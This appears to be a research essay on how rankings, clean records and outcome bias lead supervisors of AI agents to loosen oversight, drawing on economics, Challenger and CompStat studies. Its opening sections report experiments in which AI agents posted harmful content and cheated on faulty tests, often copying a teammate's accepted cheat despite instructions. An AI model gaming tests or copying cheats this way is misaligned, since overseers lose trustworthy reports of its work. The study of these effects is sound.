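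Ranking can favor safer agents when violations lose points. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten agents competed for points by choosing content to post, and each knew the others' standings. The platform removed some harmful posts and penalized the agents responsible. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and the two that chose it most often finished last. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. A company that ranked its agents this way and kept the top scorers would end up with safer agents.

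The agents don't seem to have learned much from the penalties during the tournament. They chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% after a round without one. Part of that gap may arise because the agents that choose harmful content most often are also the most likely to have posts removed. Still, a ranking that penalizes violations may do more good by helping people choose agents than by changing how each agent behaves.

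### How cheating spreads between agents

An accepted violation can also serve as an example to other agents. In some of Vaid's experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, in 4% when the record contained only honest work, and in 94% when the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat. Every agent was instructed not to cheat.

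Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. In another, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author cut copying from 96% to 68%. This is probably because an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still copy the code, and no honest program could pass the faulty test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

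The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 20% of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat before the same warning was posted, 82% cheated.

Seeing another agent cheat had little effect on later cheating once the example was no longer in view. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

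A supervisor's lax approval could therefore do more harm than the approved action itself. If the support manager approves a refund that skipped the identity check, her other agents may treat it as a precedent if they can read the case history. Refusing the next such request would not fully undo the damage while the first approval remains visible. But the experiments used programming tasks and automated or AI reviewers, so it is unknown whether a human's approval has the same effect. They also involved no rankings. An organization whose agents can't see each other's work would avoid this kind of spread.

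### How much depends on the model

The 94% figure is for GPT-5.6 Luna alone. Seeing a single accepted cheat by a teammate raised cheating from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% in the much older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. These GPT-5.6 and Claude models are the most recent in any experiment on pressure or cheating described here. *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) develops a theory of how pressure builds up over a long task, but supports it with the earlier results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

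Newer versions of a model are not reliably safer. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that violations were more common in four of the newer models and less common in five. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would produce, and both were increases. The violation rate rose from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20.

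A model can also look safe in one experiment and unsafe in another. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations under performance targets, but it copied a teammate's cheats in more than half of its submissions when Hu and colleagues showed it examples from one of their two cheating agents. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in a fifth of the runs with performance targets but copied cheats in fewer than 1% of its first attempts. Results can differ even between nearly identical tasks. In two data-analysis tasks by Li and colleagues, the models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when applying to renew a research grant. So a company can't predict from a published violation rate how its own agent will respond to a ticket target, and it would need to test again after changing the model, the target or the task.

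## How being ranked changes willingness to take risks

A person still decides how much an agent may do, and that person may be ranked too. Economists have a theory of how someone's rank should affect her willingness to take risks. Most of the evidence on it comes from students and people who work in finance.

### Why people who are behind gain from risk

A tournament, in economics, is a contest in which rewards depend on position. Suppose two operators compete to close the most tickets in a month. With one week left, the leader is 100 tickets ahead, and both expect to close the same number in the final week. The leader's chance of winning is

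P = Φ(g / σ)

where g is the lead, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between their results in the final week, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If σ is 50 tickets, the leader wins 98% of the time. Suppose the other operator now tries an untested change that could greatly speed up her agent or stall it, and σ rises to 100. Her chance of winning goes from 2% to 16%, although she expects to close no more tickets than before. She was going to lose in nearly every ordinary week, so a terrible week costs her little. For the leader, an unusually good week adds almost nothing and an unusually bad one can lose the contest.

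Contestants who start out even can also take too much risk. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models contestants who choose how hard to work and how much risk to take. If each contestant's output has a standard deviation of s, one extra unit of output raises the chance of winning by about 1 / (2s√π), so doubling s halves the benefit of effort. Both contestants may then take large risks and work little. Hvide showed that rewarding output near a moderate benchmark, instead of the highest output, could limit this.

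*Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) cites a two-player model by Nieken and Sliwka in which the leader plays safe and the other player gambles, but only if the gap between them is large enough and the safe and risky options have similar average returns. A leader might also protect her position by copying her rival. If both operators run the same model, a flaw would probably affect both, so a leader who matches her rival's looser permissions keeps most of her lead whether or not the flaw appears.

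Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds and found that those behind at mid-year increased their volatility in the rest of the year more than those ahead. But Jeffrey Busse (2001), using daily returns instead of monthly ones, found no such effect. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele (2009) found that when managers faced a high risk of losing their jobs, those who were behind cut risk compared with the leaders. A supervisor near the bottom of a ranking might likewise become stricter if she expects one serious incident to get her fired.

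Fund managers' pay and job prospects also depend on their results, so these studies can't isolate the effect of being ranked. Measuring that effect requires experiments that vary rank while keeping pay fixed.

### A lottery that separates rank from money

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, used a simple game to study how rank affects risk-taking. A computer put players in groups of six and randomly assigned them starting sums of $54, $49.50, $45, $40.50, $36 and $31.50. Each player chose between a sure $2.25 and a lottery with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. On average, the lottery is also worth $2.25 (0.75 × $9 − 0.25 × $18). Players saw their rank, but it did not affect their pay.

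The choice still affects a player's rank. The table shows where a player who takes the lottery would finish if the other five took the sure payment.

| Starting place | Place after winning | Place after losing | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1st | 5th | Down 1 place |
| 2nd | 1st | 6th | Down 0.25 |
| 3rd | 2nd | 6th | None |
| 4th | 3rd | 6th | Up 0.25 |
| 5th | 4th | 6th | Up 0.5 |
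| 6th | 5th | 6th | Up 0.75 |

The last player has a 75% chance of moving up and cannot fall, while the leader cannot rise and has a 25% chance of dropping to fifth. People usually accept a gamble of fixed size more readily when they have more money, so wealth alone should make the last player, who has the least, less willing to gamble. Yet among 202 finance professionals who played for themselves, the study's estimates imply that about 45% chose the lottery when in first place and 67% when in last place. The computer assigned the ranks at random, so differences in skill or personality can't explain the gap.

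Because the two options have the same average value, even a slight concern for rank can change the choice. Suppose a player cares only about her average gain and her rank, and values each place in the ranking at $1. In last place, she would accept the lottery if the chance of losing was below about 28%, compared with 25% if she ignored rank. In first place, her limit would be about 22%. These limits work like approval thresholds. The experiment offered only the 25% lottery, so it shows which way rank moved people's thresholds, but not how far.

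### Who reacts to an unpaid ranking

The same researchers used a longer investment game in their main study of rankings. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) reported experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students. Players divided a portfolio between a safe asset and a risky one over eight rounds, and could borrow to put up to 200% of their wealth in the risky asset. Some saw only their own results, while others also saw an anonymous ranking of their group of six after each round. The ranking again had no effect on pay. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see the ranking, but students did not.

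*Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2021) reports that professionals put another 5.1% of their wealth into the risky asset for each place further down the table, a difference of about 25 percentage points between first and last place. Students put in another 1.6% per place, an increase small enough to be chance. The difference between the two groups may also be due to chance. Going by the published margins of error, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if professionals and students reacted identically.

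The ranking did not clearly raise average risk-taking. Professionals invested an average of 97% of their wealth in the risky asset without the ranking table and 104% with it, a difference that chance could explain. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2016), an early draft, reported a statistically significant rise of 19 points. The rise shrank to 7 points after the researchers added 48 professionals to the two groups. A company that compares only the average approval rate before and after introducing a ranking could therefore miss a change among the lowest-ranked people.

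Students responded to their rank when it affected their pay or when results would be made public. Kirchler and colleagues found that students who were behind took more risk when pay depended on rank. Lindner and colleagues told some students at the start that they would name the winner of each group in front of everyone in the room, and told others that they would name the loser. Compared with students who only saw a private ranking table, average risky investment was 26 points higher among those who expected the winner to be named and 12 points higher among those who expected the loser to be named. With these announcements, each lower place in the ranking added 4.4 points, about as much as among professionals. Publicity did not clearly change the professionals' behavior.

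Finance professionals are unusually competitive, and most people who supervise AI agents are not fund managers. In a survey by Kirchler and colleagues, finance professionals rated the importance of being the best at what they do at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the general population and 6.1 for professional athletes. But workplace rankings usually show names to colleagues, so the students who expected a public announcement may be a better guide to how a customer support manager would behave than the students who saw an anonymous table.

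People's response to rank also depends on how the ranking is determined. In Krull, Pelster and Steinorth's *Skill, effort, luck* (2024), participants received starting money based on their rank. When rank reflected effort or skill, those in last place took 17.55 percentage points more risk than those in first. The gap was smaller when rank reflected luck. The study supports the general pattern with a different design and different researchers, although participants in last place differed from the leaders in money as well as rank. Operators may react strongly to a table of tickets closed because it looks like a measure of skill, even if much of the order is due to chance.

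### Gambling with other people's money

A supervisor who approves a doubtful refund is mostly risking someone else's money. To test whether people are more careful with other people's money, Kirchler and colleagues had about 603 other professionals play the six-player lottery for real clients. The 32 clients put up their own money and agreed in writing to bear any losses. Some professionals earned whatever their client earned, and others received a fixed $45. Some also saw a reminder on the decision screen that the client's own money was at stake. The shares below are calculated from the study's estimates.

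| Whose money | Reminder about client | Professional's pay | Chose lottery in 1st place | Chose lottery in last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | No client | Own result | 45% | 67% |
| Client's | No | Same as client's | 47% | 62% |
| Client's | Yes | Same as client's | 53% | 66% |
| Client's | Yes | Fixed | 58% | 62% |

Professionals who were behind also took more risks with clients' money, as long as they shared in the result. The reminder only slightly narrowed the gap in risk-taking between first and last place, and the change could be due to chance. It did not make the players in last place more cautious.

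An earlier version of the research, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel's *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry* (2018), combined this experiment with a smaller one, for a total of 965 professionals, and concluded that the effect of rank disappeared when pay was fixed. The published version calls the evidence "weak and tentative". With fixed pay, the effect of rank could not be distinguished from zero, or from the effect in the group with the same reminder and shared pay. The gap between leaders and those in last place narrowed largely because the leaders exposed their clients to more risk, while clients of last-place advisers faced nearly the same risk as before.

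Many supervisors earn a salary that doesn't change with each approval. In the model of the approval threshold, a supervisor on a fixed salary has no financial share in either the gain or the loss. If she also escapes blame, even a small concern for rank could decide whether she approves. But the professionals on fixed pay did not behave that way, since rank seemed to matter less to them. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that people may feel less emotionally involved when the money isn't theirs and their own pay is safe, which would make them more willing to gamble whatever their rank.

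Everyone in the lottery experiment saw a ranking, so it can't show whether the players in last place took more risk than they would have without one. The smaller experiment, in which 160 professionals in groups of four each managed €2,000 from two clients over eight rounds, included a group with no ranking. Kirchler and colleagues paid some of the professionals a flat €40, with or without an anonymous ranking, and paid the rest €90, €50, €10 or €10 according to their rank. When pay depended on rank, the two in each group who were behind put 23 percentage points more of the clients' money into the risky asset than the two who were ahead. With flat pay and a ranking, the difference was 9 points, with a margin of error of about 16 either way, which is compatible with no difference and with one as large as when pay depended on rank.

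In the lottery experiment, the professionals' own attitudes to financial risk predicted their choices, but their guesses about how much risk their client would accept did not. If supervisors behave similarly, a company that wants them to be cautious in their approvals can't rely on telling them that customers dislike risk.

### Rank and rule-breaking

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval (2014) studied what people will do to improve their rank when a higher rank earns them nothing. Participants received a flat wage for a task, and worked harder when they learned how they ranked. When the experimenters let them, some paid to sabotage others' work or to inflate their own score. Giving up money for a higher rank is stronger evidence that people care about rank than choosing a lottery that costs nothing on average. However, the experimenters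 offered sabotage and inflation as paid options, so nobody had to fear being caught or dismissed.

A willingness to gamble does not imply a willingness to cheat. Kirchler and colleagues cite experiments by Alain Cohn and others in which bankers who had just been reminded of their profession cheated more, but took fewer risks, than bankers who had been thinking about their private lives. The finding on cheating may not hold everywhere, because Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2019) did not reproduce it with bankers in other countries. Still, the two can evidently move in opposite directions, so a company can't infer from an experiment on fair lotteries how readily its supervisors will approve forbidden actions.

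### From ranked investors to supervisors of ranked agents

Whether a supervisor reacts like these investors depends first on whose rank the dashboard shows. If it ranks operators by the output of their agents, an operator who approves her own agent's requests is in much the same situation as an investor with clients. She makes the choice, other people bear most of the loss, and the result changes her own rank. A manager who runs all the ranked agents has no rival, but she might still feel attached to one she chose or configured. None of these experiments ranked something the participant supervised.

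Unlike an investor, who has to choose a gamble, a supervisor only has to approve one that an agent has proposed. That may make risk easier to accept, much as participants in the die-roll experiments cheated more when a program did the reporting. On the other hand, an approval leaves a record with the supervisor's name on it, while the investors played anonymously.

The largest difference between the experiment and an agent's unauthorized action is the gamble itself. The lottery was fair, its odds were on the screen, and the most the client could lose was $18, which the client had accepted in advance. Over the whole experiment, the clients made a profit of about 5%. An unauthorized action may have unknown odds and a negative average value, and the person who bears the loss usually hasn't agreed to the risk. The earlier request with a 0.3% chance of harm, for example, costs the organization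 more on average than the task is worth. A supervisor would have to care much more about rank to approve that request than to choose a lottery that costs nothing on average, unless she expects others to bear most of the loss.

How a risk's gains and losses are distributed may also matter. Kirchler and colleagues describe an experiment by Dijk and colleagues (2014) in which students who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead mostly chose assets with a small chance of a large loss. Loosening an agent's permissions resembles the second choice, because it usually saves a few minutes and occasionally causes a large loss. But the six-player lottery also had a likely gain and a less likely, larger loss, and players who were behind chose it more often, so it's unclear which supervisors such a risk would tempt most.

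In all of these games, a loss immediately lowered the player's score. A ranking by tickets closed doesn't count losses, so a manager who lets Agent A issue refunds without asking doesn't risk her rank. She has a reason to loosen permissions whether she is in first place or last. Tournament theory predicts that leaders will be cautious only when taking a risk could lower their rank. If the company subtracted wrong refunds from the score as soon as they happened, the manager in first place could lose her position by taking risks, and those near the bottom would have the most to gain from a gamble.

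## How a clean record makes supervisors less careful

A ranking that leaves out losses can also make an agent seem safer than it is. Suppose the support manager lets Agent A issue refunds without asking, and 0.3% of them go to the wrong person. The chance that the first 100 refunds are all correct is about 74%, so she will probably see 100 more closed tickets and no complaints. She may then raise the agent's refund limit, and the higher limit will probably work out at first too. Users of coding agents show a similar pattern, tending to auto-approve more actions as they gain experience.

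A clean record lowers a supervisor's estimate of p, the probability of harm, but doesn't change her approval threshold. Even a manager who has no rivals and doesn't care about rank could therefore become less careful if her dashboard counts completed work but omits harm.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count,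 seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The difference was 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study, where each student rated both endings and some remembered their earlier answers. *No luck for moral luck*, by Kneer and Machery, found a similar pattern in moral judgments: most people who considered a lucky and an unlucky person together blamed them equally, but the outcome mattered when each participant saw only one of them. A supervisor sees one ending for each action she approves, so the larger effects are probably the better guide to how outcomes affect her judgment.

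Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the decision about Agent A. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The students then read that the other student had tried each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 18 of 56 became more willing to let the other student make the next two choices, and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing, and 20 became less willing.

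Some of the students rewarded the worse decision. A red card from the unknown deck suggests that the deck contains many red cards, so a student who wins with that deck should stay with it, and one who loses should switch. The imaginary student always switched, which was the worse choice after a win. Even so, among those who read that the unknown deck came first, 13 of 29 became more willing to delegate after the wins and only 3 of 29 after the losses. The choices were hypothetical, though, and 60% of all the students did not change their answers.

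Outcomes can also be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that they may reveal what the decision-maker knew, or help the person judging the decision estimate unknown odds. Both apply to someone supervising an AI agent, so she should learn from its results, but she may conclude too much from a few of them. If she thinks an agent's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, one harmless action should raise her confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 50.2%. After 500 harmless actions, her confidence should be about 99%.

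She also hears more about her wrong refusals than her correct ones. If she blocks a legitimate refund, the customer complains, but if she blocks a fraudulent one, the fraudster may just go away. Learning how a rejected option would have turned out also affects how people judge a decision. When Baron and Hershey described a man who took a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, students rated his choice at 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 when told the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when told it would have won.

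These experiments tested how people judge other people, and they may be less forgiving of machines. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. One visible error might therefore undo the trust built by a long clean record, which gives an operator a reason to keep errors off the dashboard.

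### Near misses that count as successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't because of luck. For example, Agent A might send $4,000 to the wrong account, and the payment might bounce because that account is closed. The agent then sends the money to the right account, and the dashboard shows one more closed ticket.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers treat near-misses as successes and feel safer after them. They and Peter Madsen described one test of this in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Business students, NASA staff and space contractors evaluated a fictional manager who, short of time, had skipped a peer review and an inquiry into a possible design flaw before launching a spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a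 problem, but the sun's position happened to save the mission. In a third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager as highly after the near-miss as after the smooth mission.

In a second experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, students running a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive further and risk wrecking its wheels. Everyone received data on past failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses, and that group was more willing to take the risk. The researchers distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. If a supervisor still estimates p at 0.3% but no longer finds that alarming, a test of her approval threshold would show greater tolerance, even though neither her rank nor her share of the loss has changed.

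Near misses don't always make people less careful. In a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions (abstract reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015). *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) reports a study, co-authored by Madsen, in which NASA recognized more near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

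The support manager would learn much more from a separate count of near misses than from a count of incidents. Suppose Agent A takes 500 actions with five near misses and no harm, so a dashboard that counts only incidents shows zero. If luck prevents harm in four out of five such errors, the error rate is about 1% and the harm rate about 0.2%, or four harmful actions a day for an agent that takes 2,000 actions daily.

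Evidence of damage can change how people use autonomy. *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compares how operators ran NASA's Mars rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. Four factors were sensitive to changes in perceived risk, including how often operators let the rover drive itself.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad follows. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found such damage after several flights, but because each shuttle had come home safely, they and their managers gradually accepted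 more of it.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, urged NASA to postpone it because of the cold. According to Vice, the NASA manager Larry Mulloy replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?"

Vaughan argued that the people involved mostly followed their procedures and believed the risk was acceptable, even though that reply sounds like a man choosing the schedule over safety. If she is right, stricter penalties for recklessness would not have stopped them. Similarly, if Agent A sometimes skips an identity check that the support manager's own rules require, the manager may come to think of the check as optional after a few hundred refunds without a complaint.

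The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they looked, because none had launched in weather nearly as cold as Challenger's last launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found O-ring damage on all four earlier flights launched at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 launched in warmer weather.

The Challenger case shows how this can happen, but not how often. Vaughan studied it because it ended in disaster, and researchers study organizations that relaxed a rule without harm much less often.

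### Forgiving rule-breakers who perform well

A good result may also excuse an action that everyone knows broke the rules. In *No harm, no foul*, Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008) reported six studies in which people condemned the same conduct more harshly when it happened to turn out badly, even if they had found it acceptable before they knew the result. Thinking analytically could override the effect.

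This paper warrants caution. Lee, Mao and Paulus reported in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino* that Harvard dismissed the paper's first author in 2025 after its business school concluded that she had committed academic misconduct. Gino has said that she is innocent, and this paper is not among the four in which the blog Data Colada alleged fraud. But two of her co-authors, Don Moore and Max Bazerman, later helped repeat a related experiment that she had published in 2010. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) could not confirm that experiment's main result in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*.

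The general finding doesn't depend on Gino's work. Nobes and colleagues (2023) list ten studies by other researchers in which outcomes affected moral judgments. *Assessing ethical behavior* tested the effect in performance reviews, first with undergraduates and then with MBA students who worked full-time. In both groups, an employee's results influenced ratings of how ethically the employee had behaved. The participants read short descriptions of employees they would never have to work with. A real manager gains from a subordinate's results, and so may well be more lenient.

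Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2016), in *I don't want to be near you, unless…*, proposed that high performance gives coworkers a motive to overlook misconduct. In their three field studies, unethical employees faced less conflict and less ostracism if they performed well. These were surveys, so other differences between strong and weak performers might explain part of the pattern. The misconduct could also be fairly mild. Eckert (2016), announcing the research for Baylor University, gives wasting time, mismanaging resources and conflicts of interest as examples.

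Later research found a limit to this tolerance. The Keller Center's *The Risks of Ethical Behavior* describes a study in which employees who considered themselves more ethical than a coworker reacted more negatively when that coworker also outperformed them. Such reactions can lead people to exclude or undermine the coworker, according to Baylor University's *Feelings of Ethical Superiority Can Lead to Workplace Ostracism, Social Undermining*.

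The two findings may differ because a colleague's success can help the team while making an individual look worse. The support manager benefits from Agent A's closed tickets, which improve her own results, and she isn't compared with it. She therefore has more reason to overlook its violations than a human rival would, and ostracizing an agent can't discipline it. No published study appears to have tested whether managers excuse conduct in a high-ranking AI agent that they would punish in a low-ranking one.

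### Blaming the wrong agent

When something finally goes wrong, the supervisor has to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analyzed data from 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and the other how many to send to attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. Each decision affected the next, so players could not tell from a poor final score alone which decision was at fault.

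The timing of the defense mattered most, and players scored best when they sent defenders late and gradually. But after a bad game, players often left their defense unchanged and delayed their attack, even though the timing of the attack mattered less. After a good game, they were more likely to leave the timing of their attack unchanged. Players also became more cautious after very bad games than after very good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant when milder wins and losses were included.

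Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser, but they inferred this from the players' moves and did not analyze what players said about each adviser. The "best" strategy was the one that scored highest in these games. The experiment also did not rank the advisers.

Similar confusion could easily arise in customer support, where one agent might check identities and another pay refunds. If the first agent misidentifies a customer and the second pays the wrong person, the manager may restrict the second. The first then keeps its permissions and its clean record.

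### What zero incidents can prove

If an agent has caused no harm in n actions, the highest harm rate p that is compatible with its record at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3 / n. With any higher rate, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. For 500 actions, the limit is about 0.6%. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day could therefore be causing 12 harmful ones daily and still have had a clean first 500. This is an upper limit and not a forecast, since the true rate may be far lower.

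The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every harm, that no human screened the agent's actions, and that all the actions were of the kind in question. The limit rises quickly if any of these assumptions is false.

| What lies behind 500 actions with no recorded harm | Highest compatible harm rate | Harmful actions per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 0.6% | 12 |
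| People notice only one harm in five | 3.0% | 60 |
| A supervisor had already blocked 80% of dangerous requests and 10% of safe ones | 2.6% | 53 |
| Only 45 of the actions were refunds | 6.4% for refunds | 129 |

A manager might stop requiring approval for an agent's actions because nothing has gone wrong. It is easy to overlook that the record may be clean because she blocked dangerous requests. She can correct for this if the log also includes the requests she refused and shows which were dangerous.

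A good record can still justify more autonomy. In the earlier example, a task worth 10 and a possible loss of 10,000 gave an approval threshold of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's harm rate is below that, the manager needs about 3,000 refunds with no harmful ones among them. They should be of the size she plans to release, made by the same version of the agent under similar conditions, and old enough for mistakes to have surfaced. With such a record, she would have good reason to stop approving each refund, because the checks would waste her time and the customers'.

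If Agent A makes only 45 refunds a week, collecting 3,000 would take more than a year, and by then the company may well have changed the model or its instructions. But AI agents, unlike clerks, can be identical copies, so a company running 20 of them on similar work could pool their records and reach 3,000 in under four weeks.

Pooling helps much less when the possible loss is very large. If one mistake could cost 1,000,000 and the task is still worth 10, the threshold falls to 0.001%, and the manager would need about 300,000 harmless actions. Even 20 copies would take more than six years to perform that many, so for such actions she would do better to cap the possible loss or keep the approval step.

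## Police commanders under CompStat

In 1994, the New York Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat, a system that holds each precinct commander accountable for the crime figures of one area. Like the support manager in these examples, commanders decide how closely to check others who carry out risky actions, such as stopping and searching someone. But CompStat also measures the commanders' own performance, as a ranking of operators would. Commanders have therefore had less freedom than the manager, who can take her time deciding how far to trust a clean record because nobody above her is waiting for better numbers.

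### From crime reports to careers

Each week, the department counts and maps the crimes recorded in each precinct and compares the totals with those for an earlier period. It focuses mainly on index crimes, which are serious offenses that the FBI tracks nationally, such as murder, rape and robbery. The department's leaders then meet with commanders and question them about the figures and their plans. In New York, as Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig observed in *Policing and Management* (2022), the most senior officials ask detailed questions and expect detailed answers. In Chicago, the meetings were sporadic and top officials attended less reliably.

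*Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes how mayors monitor the police chief, the chief monitors area commanders, and the commanders monitor their officers. Good figures could help a commander win promotion, and bad ones could get him removed from his post. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) quotes a retired officer who recalled that commanders "lived in mortal fear of being embarrassed or removed from command". In the approval threshold model, these consequences make r, the value of a better position, large.

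*Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) reports that departments most often compare an area's crime with its own figure for the period just before. CompStat is therefore not always strictly a ranking, though leaders also compared precincts with each other. At a 2008 meeting, the chief who ran the NYPD's sessions called one precinct the worst at turning stops into arrests or summonses. Comparing a precinct with its own past can be harsher than ranking it, because the commander of the safest precinct in the city still has to beat last year's number.

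The system spread widely. Eterno and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which 79% of the 166 police agencies that responded were using CompStat.

### When careful work looks like idleness

Eckhouse's model explains how close monitoring can distort the work of officers who share their department's goals. In the model, an officer can shirk, do guaranteed work or do long-term work. Guaranteed work, such as arresting people for carrying drugs, reliably produces countable results. Long-term work, such as cultivating informants or investigating a complicated case, is worth more to the department but may stall without visible results. A superior who checks on the officer can't tell stalled work from shirking, and punishes both.

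The officer's payoffs are

shirking: ys − m × z

guaranteed work: yg

long-term work: yl − (1 − p) × m × z

where ys, yg and yl are the values of the three choices to the officer before any penalty, m is the probability that the superior checks, and z is the penalty. In this model, p is the chance that long-term work succeeds, and has nothing to do with the probability of harm. Guaranteed work becomes more attractive than long-term work once

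m > (yl − yg) / ((1 − p) × z)

Suppose that yl = 10, yg = 7, p = 0.4 and z = 10. The officer then prefers guaranteed work once the chance of a check exceeds 3 / 6, or 0.5. If shirking is worth 11 to the officer, the full set of choices looks like this:

| Chance of a check | Shirking | Guaranteed work | Long-term work | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 9.4 | Shirking |
| 0.4 | 7 | 7 | 7.6 | Long-term work |
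| 0.8 | 3 | 7 | 5.2 | Guaranteed work |

Some monitoring stops an officer from shirking, but more of it moves the officer from long-term investigations to arresting drug users. Long-term work is the officer's best choice only in a narrow range of monitoring, from 0.25 to 0.5. If shirking were worth more than 12, no level of monitoring would make long-term work the best choice. Harsher penalties have the same effect as more frequent checks, so doubling the penalty, z, to 20 would lower the point at which the officer switches to drug arrests from 0.5 to 0.25.

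Holmström and Milgrom's theory concerns work that an employer can't measure well, whereas in Eckhouse's model the measure may be right in the end but arrive too late. Reviewing an AI agent's requests has the second problem. If the support manager spends an afternoon reading refund requests and finds nothing wrong, a dashboard of closed tickets shows no more output than if she had taken the afternoon off. Most such reviews find nothing. If one in 200 succeeds, p is 0.005, and with the other numbers unchanged she would switch to guaranteed work once the chance of being checked passed about 0.3.

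Eckhouse's main advice follows from the last of the three payoffs. If superiors could tell stalled work from shirking and stopped punishing stalled work, the officer in the example would prefer long-term work to guaranteed work no matter how often they checked.

### Arrests and crime reports in 47 cities

Eckhouse tested the model on data from 1990 to 2013 for 47 large-city police departments. The departments adopted CompStat or a similar system at different times, half of them by 2003, so she could compare each city before and after adoption and use the other cities to control for nationwide trends.

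After adopting CompStat, departments outside New York each made an average of about 3,500 more arrests a year for minor offenses, equal to 12% of the median city's total. These offenses include drug possession, vandalism and disorderly conduct. With New York in the sample, the average increase was more than 20,000. Eckhouse calls the smaller figure a minimum, but its margin of error runs from almost zero to about 7,000.

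Arrests for minor offenses also rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of all arrests, so officers weren't simply making more arrests of every kind. However, arrests for serious offenses did not fall, and departments reported solving a larger share of serious crimes. The results give more support to the prediction that monitoring increases guaranteed work than to the prediction that it crowds out long-term work.

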